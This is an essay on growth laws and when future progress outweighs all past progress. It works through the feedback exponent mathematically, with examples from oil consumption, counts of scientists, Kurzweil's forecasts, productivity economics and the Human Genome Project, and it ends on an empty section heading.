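# When future progress outweighs past progress: proportional growth and recursive self-improvement

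## What the claim says and how a growth law decides it

Future progress outweighs past progress over some period when the gains made in that period exceed all the gains made before it. People have claimed this for science, the world economy, computer chips and, since the 1960s, artificial intelligence (AI). For AI, the claim usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems. Some of the disagreement over such claims is about facts about the future that nobody knows yet, but much of it is about arithmetic, which is easiest to follow in a case whose outcome is already known.

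Oil is such a case. In *The Energy Problem*, a televised address he gave as US president, Carter (1977) said that people had used twice as much oil in the 1950s as in the 1940s, and twice as much in the 1960s as in the 1950s. In each of those two decades, he said, "more oil was consumed than in all of man's previous history combined".

A year later, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, an article for the *American Journal of Physics*, Bartlett called this observation astounding and showed that it follows from steady growth of 7% a year. Dividing 70 by a steadily growing quantity's yearly percentage growth gives its doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 7% doubles every decade. Bartlett used the old story of the chessboard, with one grain of wheat on the first square and twice as many on each square as on the last. Every square takes one grain more than all the squares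 before it together. The fourth, for example, takes 8 grains when 7 are already on the board. On Bartlett's figures, world crude oil output grew by 7.04% a year from 1890 to 1970, doubling every 9.8 years, so each decade corresponded roughly to one more square.

Carter's remark was slightly too strong. *Oil production*, a table used in Moore and McCabe's 1989 statistics textbook, gives world crude output for selected years from 1880 to 1984. Filling the gaps with straight lines gives about 55 billion barrels for the 1950s, against 62 billion for all the years before, and about 110 billion for the 1960s, against 117 billion before. (The same method gives 262 billion barrels for all output before 1972, close to Bartlett's figure of 261 billion.) As Carter told his audience, people did use twice as much oil in each of these decades as in the one before. But they used only about 1.6 times as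 much in the 1940s as in the 1930s, and a decade outweighs the whole past only if the doubling goes all the way back.

Then the growth slowed. Carter himself put the rise in demand at the time at about 5% a year, and at that rate the pattern could not last. A decade of 5% growth after a long run of 7% adds about 0.9 times the earlier total, and steady 5% growth brings the figure down towards 0.65. The world used about 198 billion barrels in the 1970s, against 228 billion in all the years before. Had output stayed at its 1980 level, the 1980s would have added about half of the earlier total, but it fell from 59.6 million barrels a day in 1980 to 54.0 million in 1985, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *Monthly Energy Review* (2012). From 1980 to 2010 it rose by 24%, according to the EIA's *From 1980 to 2010, most regions contributed to growth* (2012). The International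 Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Global Energy Review 2026* puts the rise in oil demand in 2025 at 0.7%, while BOFIT's *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026), a Bank of Finland bulletin, cites another count that puts it at 1.3%. Both rates are too low for Carter's statement to be true of the present decade.

### The future-to-past ratio

Call the quantity whose growth is at issue the measure of progress, A. In the oil example A is all the oil used so far, and yearly output is the rate at which A rises. The future-to-past ratio is what A gains over a coming period divided by everything it has gained so far. With T years of history and a horizon of h years ahead, and with A counted from zero,

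ratio = [A(T + h) − A(T)] / A(T) = A(T + h)/A(T) − 1.

The ratio reaches 1 when A has doubled, so asking whether the next ten years will outweigh the whole past just means asking whether A will at least double in that time.

How soon A doubles depends on how the rate of advance responds to the level already reached. Economists usually write this as

dA/dt = kA^p,

where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p, the feedback exponent, expresses how strongly the rate depends on the level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems, starts from this equation (with the letter r in place of p) and sorts growth by the value of the exponent. Each doubling of A multiplies the rate by 2^p, while the distance to the next doubling is twice as long as before. So each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as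 long as the one before it, and the whole family of curves comes out of that one factor.

When p = 0, the rate does not depend on the level. A rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The ratio of future to past progress is h/T, so future progress outweighs past progress only if the horizon h is longer than the process's whole history T.

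When p is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up as A rises, but less than proportionally. Integrating from A = 0 at t = 0 gives A^(1−p) = (1 − p)kt, so A grows as t^m, where m = 1/(1 − p). A grows as t^2 when p = 1/2 and as t^4 when p = 3/4. The ratio of progress over the next h to progress over the past T is (1 + h/T)^m − 1. Each doubling still takes longer than the last, but the slowdown is milder when p is closer to 1.

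At p = 1 the rate is proportional to the level, so A rises by a constant percentage and the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. Every doubling takes the same time, D = (ln 2)/k. The ratio is 2^(h/D) − 1, which depends only on the horizon h and the doubling time D. It does not depend on T, so it is the same whether the process is fifty years old or five thousand.

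When p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At p = 2 it takes half as long, so if the next doubling takes six years, the following ones take three years, one and a half years, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into twelve years. The curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The word has only that meaning here. With s years left before the singularity, the ratio at p = 2 is h/(s − h), which exceeds 1 once the horizon h is longer than half the remaining time.

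Two common kinds of growth do not fit the power law. In logarithmic growth, the rate falls exponentially as the level rises (dA/dt = e^(−A) gives A = ln(1 + t)), so doubling the level requires roughly squaring the elapsed time. Growth towards a ceiling starts out exponential and ends flat. Its standard equation is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The second term is tiny while A is small and cancels the first as A approaches K, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve. The ratio of future to past progress can never exceed (K − A)/A. A process at 1% of its ceiling can still add 99 times its past progress, one at 50% can add an equal amount, and one at 90% can add only about 0.11 times as much.

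### Fifty years back and ten years ahead

The table uses these formulas to calculate how much a process that has run for fifty years will add in the next ten. Early on, the two logistic curves double every five years.

| Growth law | Feedback exponent p | Ratio over the next 10 years | Years until the ratio reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | not a power law | 0.05 | 2,550 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.2 | 50 |
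| Quadratic | 1/2 | 0.44 | 21 |
| Fourth power of time | 3/4 | 1.07 | 9.5 |
| Exponential, doubling in 50 years | 1 | 0.15 | 50 |
| Exponential, doubling in 5 years | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Hyperbola, 12 years before its singularity | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Logistic, at 1% of its ceiling | not a power law | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Logistic, at 90% of its ceiling | not a power law | 0.08 | never |

The slow exponential comes out below the straight line partly because of how the past is counted. The linear process started from zero fifty years ago, but an exponential never starts from zero, so its past includes whatever had accumulated before then. If the past includes only the gains of the last fifty years, the figure for the slow exponential rises from 0.15 to 0.30 and the figure for the hyperbola from 5 to 6.2. The other rows hardly change, and no row crosses 1.

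The rest of the reason is the time horizon. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, updated in January 2018, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially without ever producing a "wealth explosion". Over ten years, the interest adds about a tenth of the starting balance. After seventy years, it has added more than the starting balance.

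### Four conditions

Future progress outweighs past progress only if four conditions hold, any of which can fail on its own. The growth law must be strong enough for the period in question, the horizon must be longer than the next doubling takes, there must be room for that doubling below any ceiling, and the measure must matter to the person making the claim.

The law is the hardest of these to establish from a record. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case, since any p other than 1 gives a different kind of curve. At p = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so the doubling time itself doubles after ten doublings. At p = 1.1, each takes about 7% less time, and the equation reaches its singularity after about fifteen of the present doubling times. All three values of p will fit a record of three or four doublings about equally well, given ordinary measurement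 error. Their forecasts hardly differ over the next doubling or two but diverge widely in the long run, which is one reason to keep claims about the future-to-past ratio to short horizons.

Showing that some feedback exists is not enough either. Princeton CITP considers a machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. More intelligence brings faster improvement, but the machine's intelligence grows only as T log T, "barely more than linear in T". Over the table's window, that comes to about 0.26, compared with 0.2 for a straight line.

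A story from Bartlett shows how much estimates of how long a resource will last depend on the assumed growth law. A friend told him that at least as much oil lay undiscovered under the United States as the country had ever used. Since about 120 years had passed since the first discovery, the friend expected the new oil to last another 120. Bartlett replied that it would last one doubling time, or about a decade. For the sake of argument, both took the undiscovered oil to equal all the oil used so far, but the friend assumed constant consumption and Bartlett assumed exponential growth, so their estimates differed by a factor of about twelve.

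Room below a ceiling is best counted in doublings. Bartlett used the geophysicist M. King Hubbert's estimate that the world would produce 1,952 billion barrels of oil in total, of which 261 billion, or 13.4%, had been produced by 1972. The remainder was about 6.5 times everything produced before, which left room for fewer than three doublings of cumulative production. At 7% growth a year, the remaining oil would have lasted 29.8 years from 1970. Adding a very generous allowance for shale oil, which made the resource 45% larger, extended that only to 34.6 years. A poor estimate of the ceiling is therefore enough to judge whether the next doubling will happen, provided that the ceiling is far off. For the same reason, raising the ceiling does little to prolong exponential growth.

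The pattern in oil ended because the growth law changed, not because production hit a ceiling. Carter expected world production to be unable to rise any further at some point in the 1980s, but production in 2010 was 24% higher than in 1980. On Hubbert's estimate, most of the oil was still in the ground when the growth slowed. This is a caution against arguing that progress must continue at its old percentage rate because physical limits are distant, since distant limits allow another doubling without causing it.

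Finally, the measure has to track something people care about. Princeton CITP points out that computing power grew by about 60% a year for several decades, or roughly ten-billion-fold, while human life changed far less. People value computing power for what it contributes to other things, such as health. Each further doubling of computing power improves health by less, so health has grown more like the savings account. Even if the next decade will add more computing power than all of history, a patient can infer very little from that about how much their health will improve.

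### How a logarithm reverses the verdict

A more awkward problem is that the ratio of future to past progress depends on the scale used, even when everyone agrees on what is improving. Take the exponential with a five-year doubling time. In the original units, the ratio of progress in the next ten years to progress in the past fifty is 3. If we count doublings instead, which means taking the logarithm, growth becomes a straight line, with ten doublings in the past fifty years and two in the next ten, so the ratio is 0.2. In terms of the equations, if dA/dt = kA and B = ln A, then dB/dt = k, so the feedback exponent goes from 1 to 0 without any change in the world.

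Computer chess is a real example of this. Players' strength is commonly measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%. A Princeton CITP post plots the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s and finds a nearly straight line over more than thirty years, although the programs' computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The post takes Elo to be the natural measure of skill and concludes that exponential inputs produced only linear output. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* disputes that reading. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On that measure, the same programs improved exponentially.

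Suppose a program gains 40 Elo points every year. It has gained 2,000 points in the past fifty years and will gain 400 in the next ten, so the ratio of future to past progress is 0.2. If we measure the same progress by the program's odds against a fixed opponent, the ratio is about 9, because each 400-point gain multiplies those odds by ten.

Something similar happens with percentages. A system that improves from getting 90% of its tasks right to 99% has raised its success rate by a tenth, and by that measure it was already near its ceiling. But its average run between failures has grown from 10 tasks to 100, a gain equal to 9 times the earlier length, on a scale with no ceiling. A user who has to check every answer anyway may care mostly about the success rate, while someone who wants to leave the system alone for a day cares about the length of the run. The curve doesn't show which scale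 is right, so a claim that the future outweighs the past needs a separate reason for its scale, such as what people can do at each level or what they would pay for it. The same difficulty affects every scale of AI capability.

### Three claims that are often run together

People who say that past progress is negligible compared with future progress may mean that the future outweighs the past over some horizon, that growth is faster than exponential, so the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, or that growth is heading for a singularity. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

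Future progress can outweigh past progress without exponential growth. Growth with the fourth power of time is slower in the long run than any exponential, yet in the table its ratio of future to past progress passes 1 within ten years. Linear growth passes 1 within fifty. Growth can also be faster than exponential and approach a singularity while adding little in the near future compared with the past. For example, hyperbolic growth with p = 2 and a hundred years left before the singularity adds only 0.11 times its past progress in the next ten years. So even a successful argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible would leave open whether the next decade of AI progress will outweigh all earlier progress, which depends on the doubling time and the room left for growth.

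In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every exponent above 1 gives both faster-than-exponential growth and a singularity, so the two are easy to confuse. But growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. A quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on will overtake every exponential, yet it is finite on every date. Princeton CITP treats faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out because an earlier post in its series argued that the growth rate of machine intelligence will not literally become infinite. It then moves on to exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis. The argument against a literal singularity may well be sound, but it does not rule out faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite.

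Each claim requires more evidence than the last. An estimate of the current doubling time, with some reason to expect one more doubling, will support the claim that the future outweighs the past. Detecting faster-than-exponential growth requires a series long enough for the doubling times to shrink visibly. No finite record can establish a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that whether a curve reaches infinity by a finite date depends on how the rate responds to the level all the way up, and that exceptional growth at some later stage can make up for poor growth earlier. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone working on such models believes the infinity will actually arrive. They claim instead that a hyperbola fits some stretch of the path better than an equally simple curve would, before a ceiling or something else takes over.

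The claim that a quantity will reach a singularity has the advantage of depending less on the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too. Only a scale with an upper limit, such as a percentage, turns the singularity into an ordinary arrival at 100%. The choice of scale also matters somewhat less well before that date. On a logarithmic scale, the hyperbola in the table gains about 1.8 in the next ten years and 1.6 in the past fifty, so its ratio is still above 1, at 1.09. The ratio for the exponential with the five-year doubling time drops from 3 to 0.2.

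## Science and technology as a whole

The historian Derek de Solla Price made a claim about scientists that resembles Carter's remark about oil. On the first page of *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he wrote that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were then alive, on "any reasonable definition of a scientist", as quoted by Today in Science History. People repeated the line so often that a commentary on a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, warned that new readers might think Price was quoting someone else.

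### Why most scientists are always alive

Price's figure follows if the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every 15 years and each of them lives for 45 years after entering the profession. The total doubles three times in 45 years, so 45 years ago it was an eighth of today's. Everyone in that eighth has died, and the other seven eighths, or 87.5%, are alive. If the total doubles every D years and scientists live for c years after entering the profession, the living share is 1 − 2^(−c/D).

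The long-term record is roughly consistent with this. According to *The father of scientometrics* (Marchant, 2010), Price concluded that science had grown by five orders of magnitude, or more than 16 doublings, since the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, was founded in 1660. Over three centuries, that is one doubling about every 18 years, which implies that 82% of all scientists who have ever lived are alive now.

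The formula does not depend on the date. If the doubling time and the length of a career stay the same, most scientists who have ever lived are alive whether the year is 1700, 1800 or 1963. Price argued that steady exponential growth therefore could not explain why "Big Science" arrived in the twentieth century in particular, since every generation of scientists experiences the same proportional growth.

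Gastfriend writes in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* that if science is growing exponentially, the technological upheavals of the past 200 years are "only the tip of the iceberg". A high share of scientists being alive today does not show that this growth will continue, because the share is just as high in the last year of exponential growth as in any other, and it falls slowly afterwards. Had the yearly intake of new scientists stopped rising in 1963, about two thirds of all scientists in history would still have been alive in 2008.

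Measured by headcount, though, Gastfriend's conclusion doesn't need much further growth. With a 15-year doubling time, the number of new scientists each year is 4.6% of everyone who has ever entered the profession. Even if the yearly intake stayed at that level, the next 22 years would bring in as many scientists as all earlier history. With continued doubling, it would take 15 years. The weak step is inferring scientific advances from the number of scientists, since a count of researchers measures the input to science and not its output.

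Price expected the growth to end. He wrote that if science kept growing as it had, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, and he put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. Doubling every 15 years multiplies the number of scientists by about 100 in a century. If they started as 1% of a constant population, they would make up roughly all of it by the end.

The number of publications has not levelled off yet. Wang and Barabási (2021) report in *Big Science* that the scientific literature doubles every 12 years and has grown exponentially, virtually without interruption, for decades. This doesn't refute Price, because the literature has no limit of the same kind. Scientists can each publish more papers, or spread the same findings over more papers.

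### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made a much bolder claim about technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that people expect the future to resemble the present, and forecast that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, instead of 100. The forecast rests on a rule he gives in *Reinventing humanity*, that the rate of technological innovation doubles every decade.

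Doubling the rate of progress every decade roughly reproduces the figure of 20,000. One year of progress here means the progress made in a year at the rate in 2000. If the first decade of the century runs at twice that rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress. This method overstates the total because it applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, or about 14,800 years.

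Kurzweil seems to have counted in whole decades. He also says that the achievements of the twentieth century equal about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Going backwards by decades gives 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which adds up to 20, while the smooth curve gives 14.4. Counting by decades inflates the totals for both centuries by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. By either method, the twenty-first century adds 1,023 times as much progress as all the time before it.

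If the rate of progress has always doubled every ten years, accumulated progress has too. This is ordinary proportional growth, as in Carter's account of oil. If it continues for another century, accumulated progress will double ten times, so that century will add 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 times as much progress as all the time before it.

*Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), a summary of a talk, states that the next 90 years will bring changes equivalent to those of the last 10,000 years. By Kurzweil's own rule, this is a huge understatement. Counted by decades, the next 90 years would bring roughly 10,000 years of progress *at today's rate*. Progress was so slow for most of the last 10,000 years that they amount to only about 20 years at today's rate, and the next decade alone would match them.

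The 2001 essay also contains a stronger claim, that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. If the growth rate g in dA/dt = gA rises as g₀e^(ct), the solution becomes

A = A₀ exp[(g₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)],

an exponential inside an exponential, which outgrows every ordinary exponential without reaching a singularity. The forecast of 20,000 years doesn't need this stronger law, and evidence against the stronger law would leave the forecast standing.

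Kurzweil's explanation of the acceleration has caused some confusion. He says that the next "20 years" of progress will take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes this as a series of doublings that continues with "and so on", and objects that such growth quickly becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, the curve would reach infinity in 2028. But on a smooth curve whose rate doubles every decade, the intervals shrink more slowly. Successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum grows without limit. Bess's more general point, that exponential growth cannot go on forever in practice, also applies to this curve, but it doesn't tell us when the growth will stop.

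The bigger problem with the 20,000-year figure is that it's unclear what it measures. Innovations have no natural unit, and as with the chess ratings, a different scale can reverse the conclusion. Economic productivity is an imperfect measure of technology, but other people have measured it over long periods and in many countries.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Economists usually measure the contribution of technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In a common formula, output is

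Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is hours worked, α is a number around 0.3, and A is TFP. If output rises by 3% while labour and capital together account for 2%, TFP has risen by about 1%. Textbook models assume that TFP grows by a constant percentage.

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. He compares forecasts from the two assumptions using TFP series for the United States and 22 other countries from 1890 to 2019, and a separate series for US business. In one comparison, he fits an exponential curve and a straight line to US data from 1947 to 1983, then uses each to predict TFP up to 2019. The straight line comes close to the actual figures, while the exponential curve is far too high.

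US total factor productivity, set to 1 in 1947, rose by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of about 2.5% at first but only about 1% sixty years later, because the level had risen. On Philippon's account, the productivity slowdown that has long puzzled economists appears only in the percentage growth rate, and the yearly increment stayed constant.

Philippon also re-estimated each model's trend every year and checked its forecast ten years later. For the United States, the exponential model's errors were 25 to 40% larger than the linear model's, and across the 23 countries they were typically 30 to 60% larger. The linear model was more accurate in every country. Philippon compares forecasts because a good fit to past data proves little. Both models fit the years 1947 to 1983 equally well, and he estimates that it takes at least ten years of later data to tell them apart.

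When TFP rises by constant increments, people's incomes rise by larger amounts each year, although the percentage growth rate drifts towards zero. Incomes rise this way because better technology makes it worthwhile to install more capital. Output per hour rises roughly as A^(1/(1−α)), where A is TFP, so if α is 0.3 it rises as TFP to the power 1.43. In the growth law, p is then 0 for TFP and 0.3 for output per hour.

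Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and leading theorist of long-run growth, describes the record differently. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he puts US growth at a stable rate of roughly 2% a year for 150 years. That is hard to reconcile with a growth rate drifting towards zero, but the two descriptions look fairly similar on a graph. Philippon shows that a quadratic curve fits US output per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential does. The difference is hard to see on the usual logarithmic plot, where the exponential's error of about $8,000 per person at the end of the series looks small.

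The table compares these laws with Kurzweil's, starting from 2000. Each figure is the future-to-past ratio.

| Measure and growth law | Next 10 years | Next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's progress, doubling every decade | 1 | 1,023 |
| Output growing by 2% a year | 0.22 | 6.2 |
| Output per hour, with TFP rising by constant amounts | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| TFP rising by constant amounts | 0.11 | 1.07 |

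Whichever economist is right, progress over the next decade will be far smaller than all past progress, and progress over the next century will be between one and six times as large as all past progress, rather than a thousand times. The yearly gain in TFP hardly changed between 1947 and 2019. If it had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil's rule requires of progress, it would have been nearly 150 times as large in 2019 as in 1947.

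Kurzweil could reply that productivity is the wrong measure, and that technology has advanced much faster than its economic effects. Jones's article partly supports this. He notes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. He explains the difference by "weak links": a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If he is right, the records of fast technological progress and slower productivity growth can both be accurate. But anyone who uses the 20,000 years to forecast how much human life will change has to explain why the weak links will stop limiting technology's effects.

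### Objections to the straight line

Philippon's straight line gets steeper at three breaks. US increments jumped around 1930, which he connects with the spread of electricity and other inventions of the second industrial revolution. For earlier centuries he used British income per person as a rough substitute for TFP and found further breaks around 1650 and 1830. Just after the three breaks, the yearly increment was 0.35%, 0.82% and 3.26% of the level at the time. Growth is additive between the breaks, and the breaks account for most of the upward curve in the long record.

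The review *Is growth linear, not exponential?* finds the paper's evidence for the twentieth century compelling but criticizes it for leaving out the most interesting part. Philippon suggests that breaks arrive at random, with a probability of 0.5 to 1% a year. But growth has sped up over the long run, so the breaks should become larger and closer together, which a constant probability does not explain.

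Leaving out new breaks matters more over longer periods. On Philippon's probabilities, the chance of a new break is 5 to 10% over a decade but 39 to 63% over a century. The ratio of 0.11 for the next ten years is therefore a reasonable forecast if his model is right, but the ratio of 1.07 for the century assumes that no invention on the scale of electricity arrives in that time.

Other critics think the straight line owes its success to how it treats volatility rather than to the trend. US growth rates became less volatile over the period. A straight line with constant noise fits this pattern because the same absolute fluctuation is a smaller percentage of a higher level, whereas the standard exponential model assumes that percentage fluctuations stay the same size. *Report likelihood ratios* calculated how probable each model makes the actual US figures since 1954. The straight line made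 them about 50 times as probable as the exponential did, but only 1.56 times as probable once both models allowed for declining volatility. A ratio of 1.56 would move someone who starts undecided between the two models to 61% confidence in the straight line.

The same critique applied both models to the long British series, with breaks in each, and here the exponential was favored by a factor of 3,742. According to the critique, the exact number is unreliable because the fitting software had trouble finding the best break dates. Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt that constant increments describe the centuries before 1900.

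Breaks also give a model more freedom to fit the data. A comment on *Is growth linear, not exponential?* reports a simulation in which TFP grew exponentially for 133 years, at 0.7% a year with realistic noise. A line with one break still fitted the data better than an exponential curve did. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from how well a broken line fits past data, but it does not apply to Philippon's main test, which compares forecasts with data not used to make them.

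A follow-up paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), addresses several of these complaints. Its first author is Callum Jones of the US Federal Reserve, not Charles Jones. The paper compares the two models on US data from 1890 to 2022. In each year, each model produced a probability distribution for TFP ten years later and was scored on the probability it had given to the actual outcome. The comparison started with a 90% probability on the exponential model. That figure barely changed until about the 1970s, but by the end of the series nearly all the weight had shifted to the additive model. The result held after allowing for breaks in both models' trends, and again after allowing for changes in volatility.

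I would be wrong to read near-certainty into that.

Ten-year forecasts made in successive years have nine years in common, so a single surprise is counted many times. The test damps the scores, which offsets part of this. By the paper's own account, the test could not reject models with a weaker upward curve than the exponential. *Report likelihood ratios* similarly asks why the alternative to an exponential should be a straight line when there are polynomials in between. In the growth law, the evidence since 1930 counts against p = 1 for TFP but does not show that p = 0.

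The international results are similar. The additive model forecast better in all but one of the 23 countries, and TFP in Taiwan and South Korea rose in nearly straight lines even during their economic miracles. China's record, which has a break around 1980, was inconclusive. Critics reply that poorer countries normally slow down as they catch up with richer ones, so their records are weak evidence about growth at the technological frontier.

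TFP is also open to doubt because it is a residual, which includes whatever the formula leaves out. TFP follows Philippon's straight line when it includes the gains from better education. In the US business series that excludes those gains, the increments shrink slightly over time. If schooling cannot keep improving as it did in the twentieth century, future increments may be smaller than past ones.

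### How growing effort produces steady growth

So far the growth law has related progress only to the level already reached. But the number of researchers has also changed, and the usual way to include it is an equation that Charles Jones put forward in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, usually TFP, and L is now research effort instead of hours worked. The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much additional effort speeds up research at a given moment. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year. Progress less than doubles when λ is below 1, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

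The last term describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and 1 − β is the feedback exponent p. With constant effort, growth is exponential when β = 0, linear when β = 1 and hyperbolic when β is negative. When β is above 1, each advance makes the next one harder, and the absolute amount of progress each year shrinks.

Philippon tests the exponential model with a thought experiment in which the US productivity boom of the 1930s came twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, TFP today would be 58% higher and output per hour twice as high, because later growth would have compounded the early gain. Under additive growth, TFP would be about 10% higher and output per hour about 15% higher. He finds the larger figures implausible. He adds that a microscope that helps chemists find new molecules can lead to exponential growth only if those molecules in turn help to build better microscopes.

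Steady percentage growth can nevertheless occur without such strong feedback. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β).

As A rises, the last factor shrinks, provided that β is positive. For g to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If research effort grows by n per cent a year, this requires λn = βg, so

g = (λ/β) n.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology (A) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1/2, cumulative effort must quadruple for technology to double, and effort that grows by 4% a year makes technology grow by 2% a year. If technology gets ahead of effort, further progress becomes harder and growth slows until effort catches up.

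A century and a half of steady 2% growth is therefore poor evidence that p equals 1. With λ = 1 and β = 2, p is −1, so each advance makes the next one harder, yet technology still grows exponentially for as long as research effort does. This case looks different from p = 1 only when effort stops growing. If effort levelled off in this example, the next doubling of technology would take 75 years instead of 35, and the one after that would take 300.

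Measured research effort has risen a great deal without raising the growth rate of TFP, the puzzle that Jones's equation was meant to explain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) examines this puzzle in the US economy as a whole and in case studies that include farming, medicine and computer chips. It divides the growth rate by research effort to get what it calls research productivity, and finds that research productivity is falling. This definition makes that result almost automatic wherever effort rises and the growth rate does not. If eight times as many researchers produce the same percentage growth, each contributes an eighth as much.

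Critics object that the definition takes exponential growth as the standard. If technology naturally advances by constant amounts, a falling percentage rate is not evidence that research is getting harder. This objection matters a lot for chips, but less for productivity as a whole. Since World War II, US TFP has grown by about the same amount each year while research effort has increased, so the gain per researcher has fallen even in absolute terms.

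Callum Jones and colleagues suggest that p, the exponent on past technology, is close to zero, which would make β about 1. But this fits constant increments only if research effort was constant. US TFP rose about 2.8-fold between 1947 and 2019. If effective research effort rose, say, eightfold over the same years, constant increments at λ = 1 would require a β of about 3 and a p of about −2. Jones and colleagues accept that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of research productivity. They also point out that official R&D spending covers only a fraction of innovation, and that estimates of the exponent based on it are unstable.

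One possible explanation, which Philippon mentions, raises the problem of scale again. In this model, researchers try ideas at random and only the best one counts. The quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, which makes good ideas rare enough that each doubling of the number of tries raises the quality of the best idea by the same amount. If effort grows exponentially, technology then improves linearly, like the chess ratings.

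The growth of research effort therefore matters as much as the feedback from technology. A country can raise its effort for a while by turning a larger share of its people into researchers, but that share cannot exceed 100%, the same limit as in Price's doomsday. Once the share can rise no further, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, unless machines take over some of the work. Charles Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, though he expects weak links to delay the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents his argument as a case for modest effects over that period, even if AI capabilities keep improving very rapidly.

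## The Human Genome Project and a survey of AI researchers

Some research projects, unlike science as a whole, have a defined end, and people often forecast when a project will reach it from the share of the work already done. If researchers have finished a share f of the work in T years and continue at a constant rate, the rest will take T(1 − f)/f years. If the finished share instead doubles every D years, the rest will take D log₂(1/f) years. A project that is 1% done after seven years would need another 693 years at a constant rate, but about 6.6 years if the finished share doubled every year.

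Kurzweil uses the Human Genome Project to show how badly the first formula can fail. This international, publicly funded project began in October 1990 and was scheduled to take 15 years to read the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. According to Kurzweil, the laboratories had sequenced about 1% of the genome by the halfway point and finished after seven more doublings.

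### From 1% to a finished genome

He is right about the outcome. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the project for the US National Institutes of Health, says the project finished the sequence in April 2003, more than two years ahead of schedule.

The project did not progress in seven even doublings. By the halfway point, in the spring of 1998, the laboratories had finished perhaps 3 or 4% of the genome, and Kurzweil's figure of 1% fits 1996 better. Doubling every year from 3 or 4% would have brought the laboratories to between 13 and 18% by June 2000, but that month the project announced a working draft that covered about 90%. The laboratories produced most of the draft in roughly fifteen months, then took almost three years to close its gaps and correct its errors.

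The slow start was deliberate. In the early years the laboratories mapped the chromosomes, sequenced smaller genomes such as that of yeast, and worked on cheaper methods. They began pilot projects in large-scale human sequencing in 1996 and moved to full scale in 1999. The 1% was therefore an accurate count of the bases sequenced, but it understated how much of the work the laboratories had done.

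Increased funding explains only part of the burst. US federal funding for the project rose less than threefold, from about $135 million in 1991 to about $360 million in 2000, though a growing share went to sequencing. In May 1998 the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer and the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years. Perkin-Elmer was also releasing a faster automated sequencing machine, which it sold to Celera's public rivals too. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, promptly increased its support for the public project, whose leaders moved their deadline forward to 2003 and then added the draft as an earlier goal. The new machine, the competitor and much of the extra money arrived so close together that it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

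None of these causes is feedback from the bases already sequenced. Sequencing one base does little to help anyone sequence the next, so the project is weak evidence for a feedback exponent of 1. Its progress looks more like the growth that comes from rising research effort in Jones's equation. If the laboratories had kept their 1996 staff and machines, the pessimists' straight line would have been about right.

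### Cheaper genomes and dearer drugs

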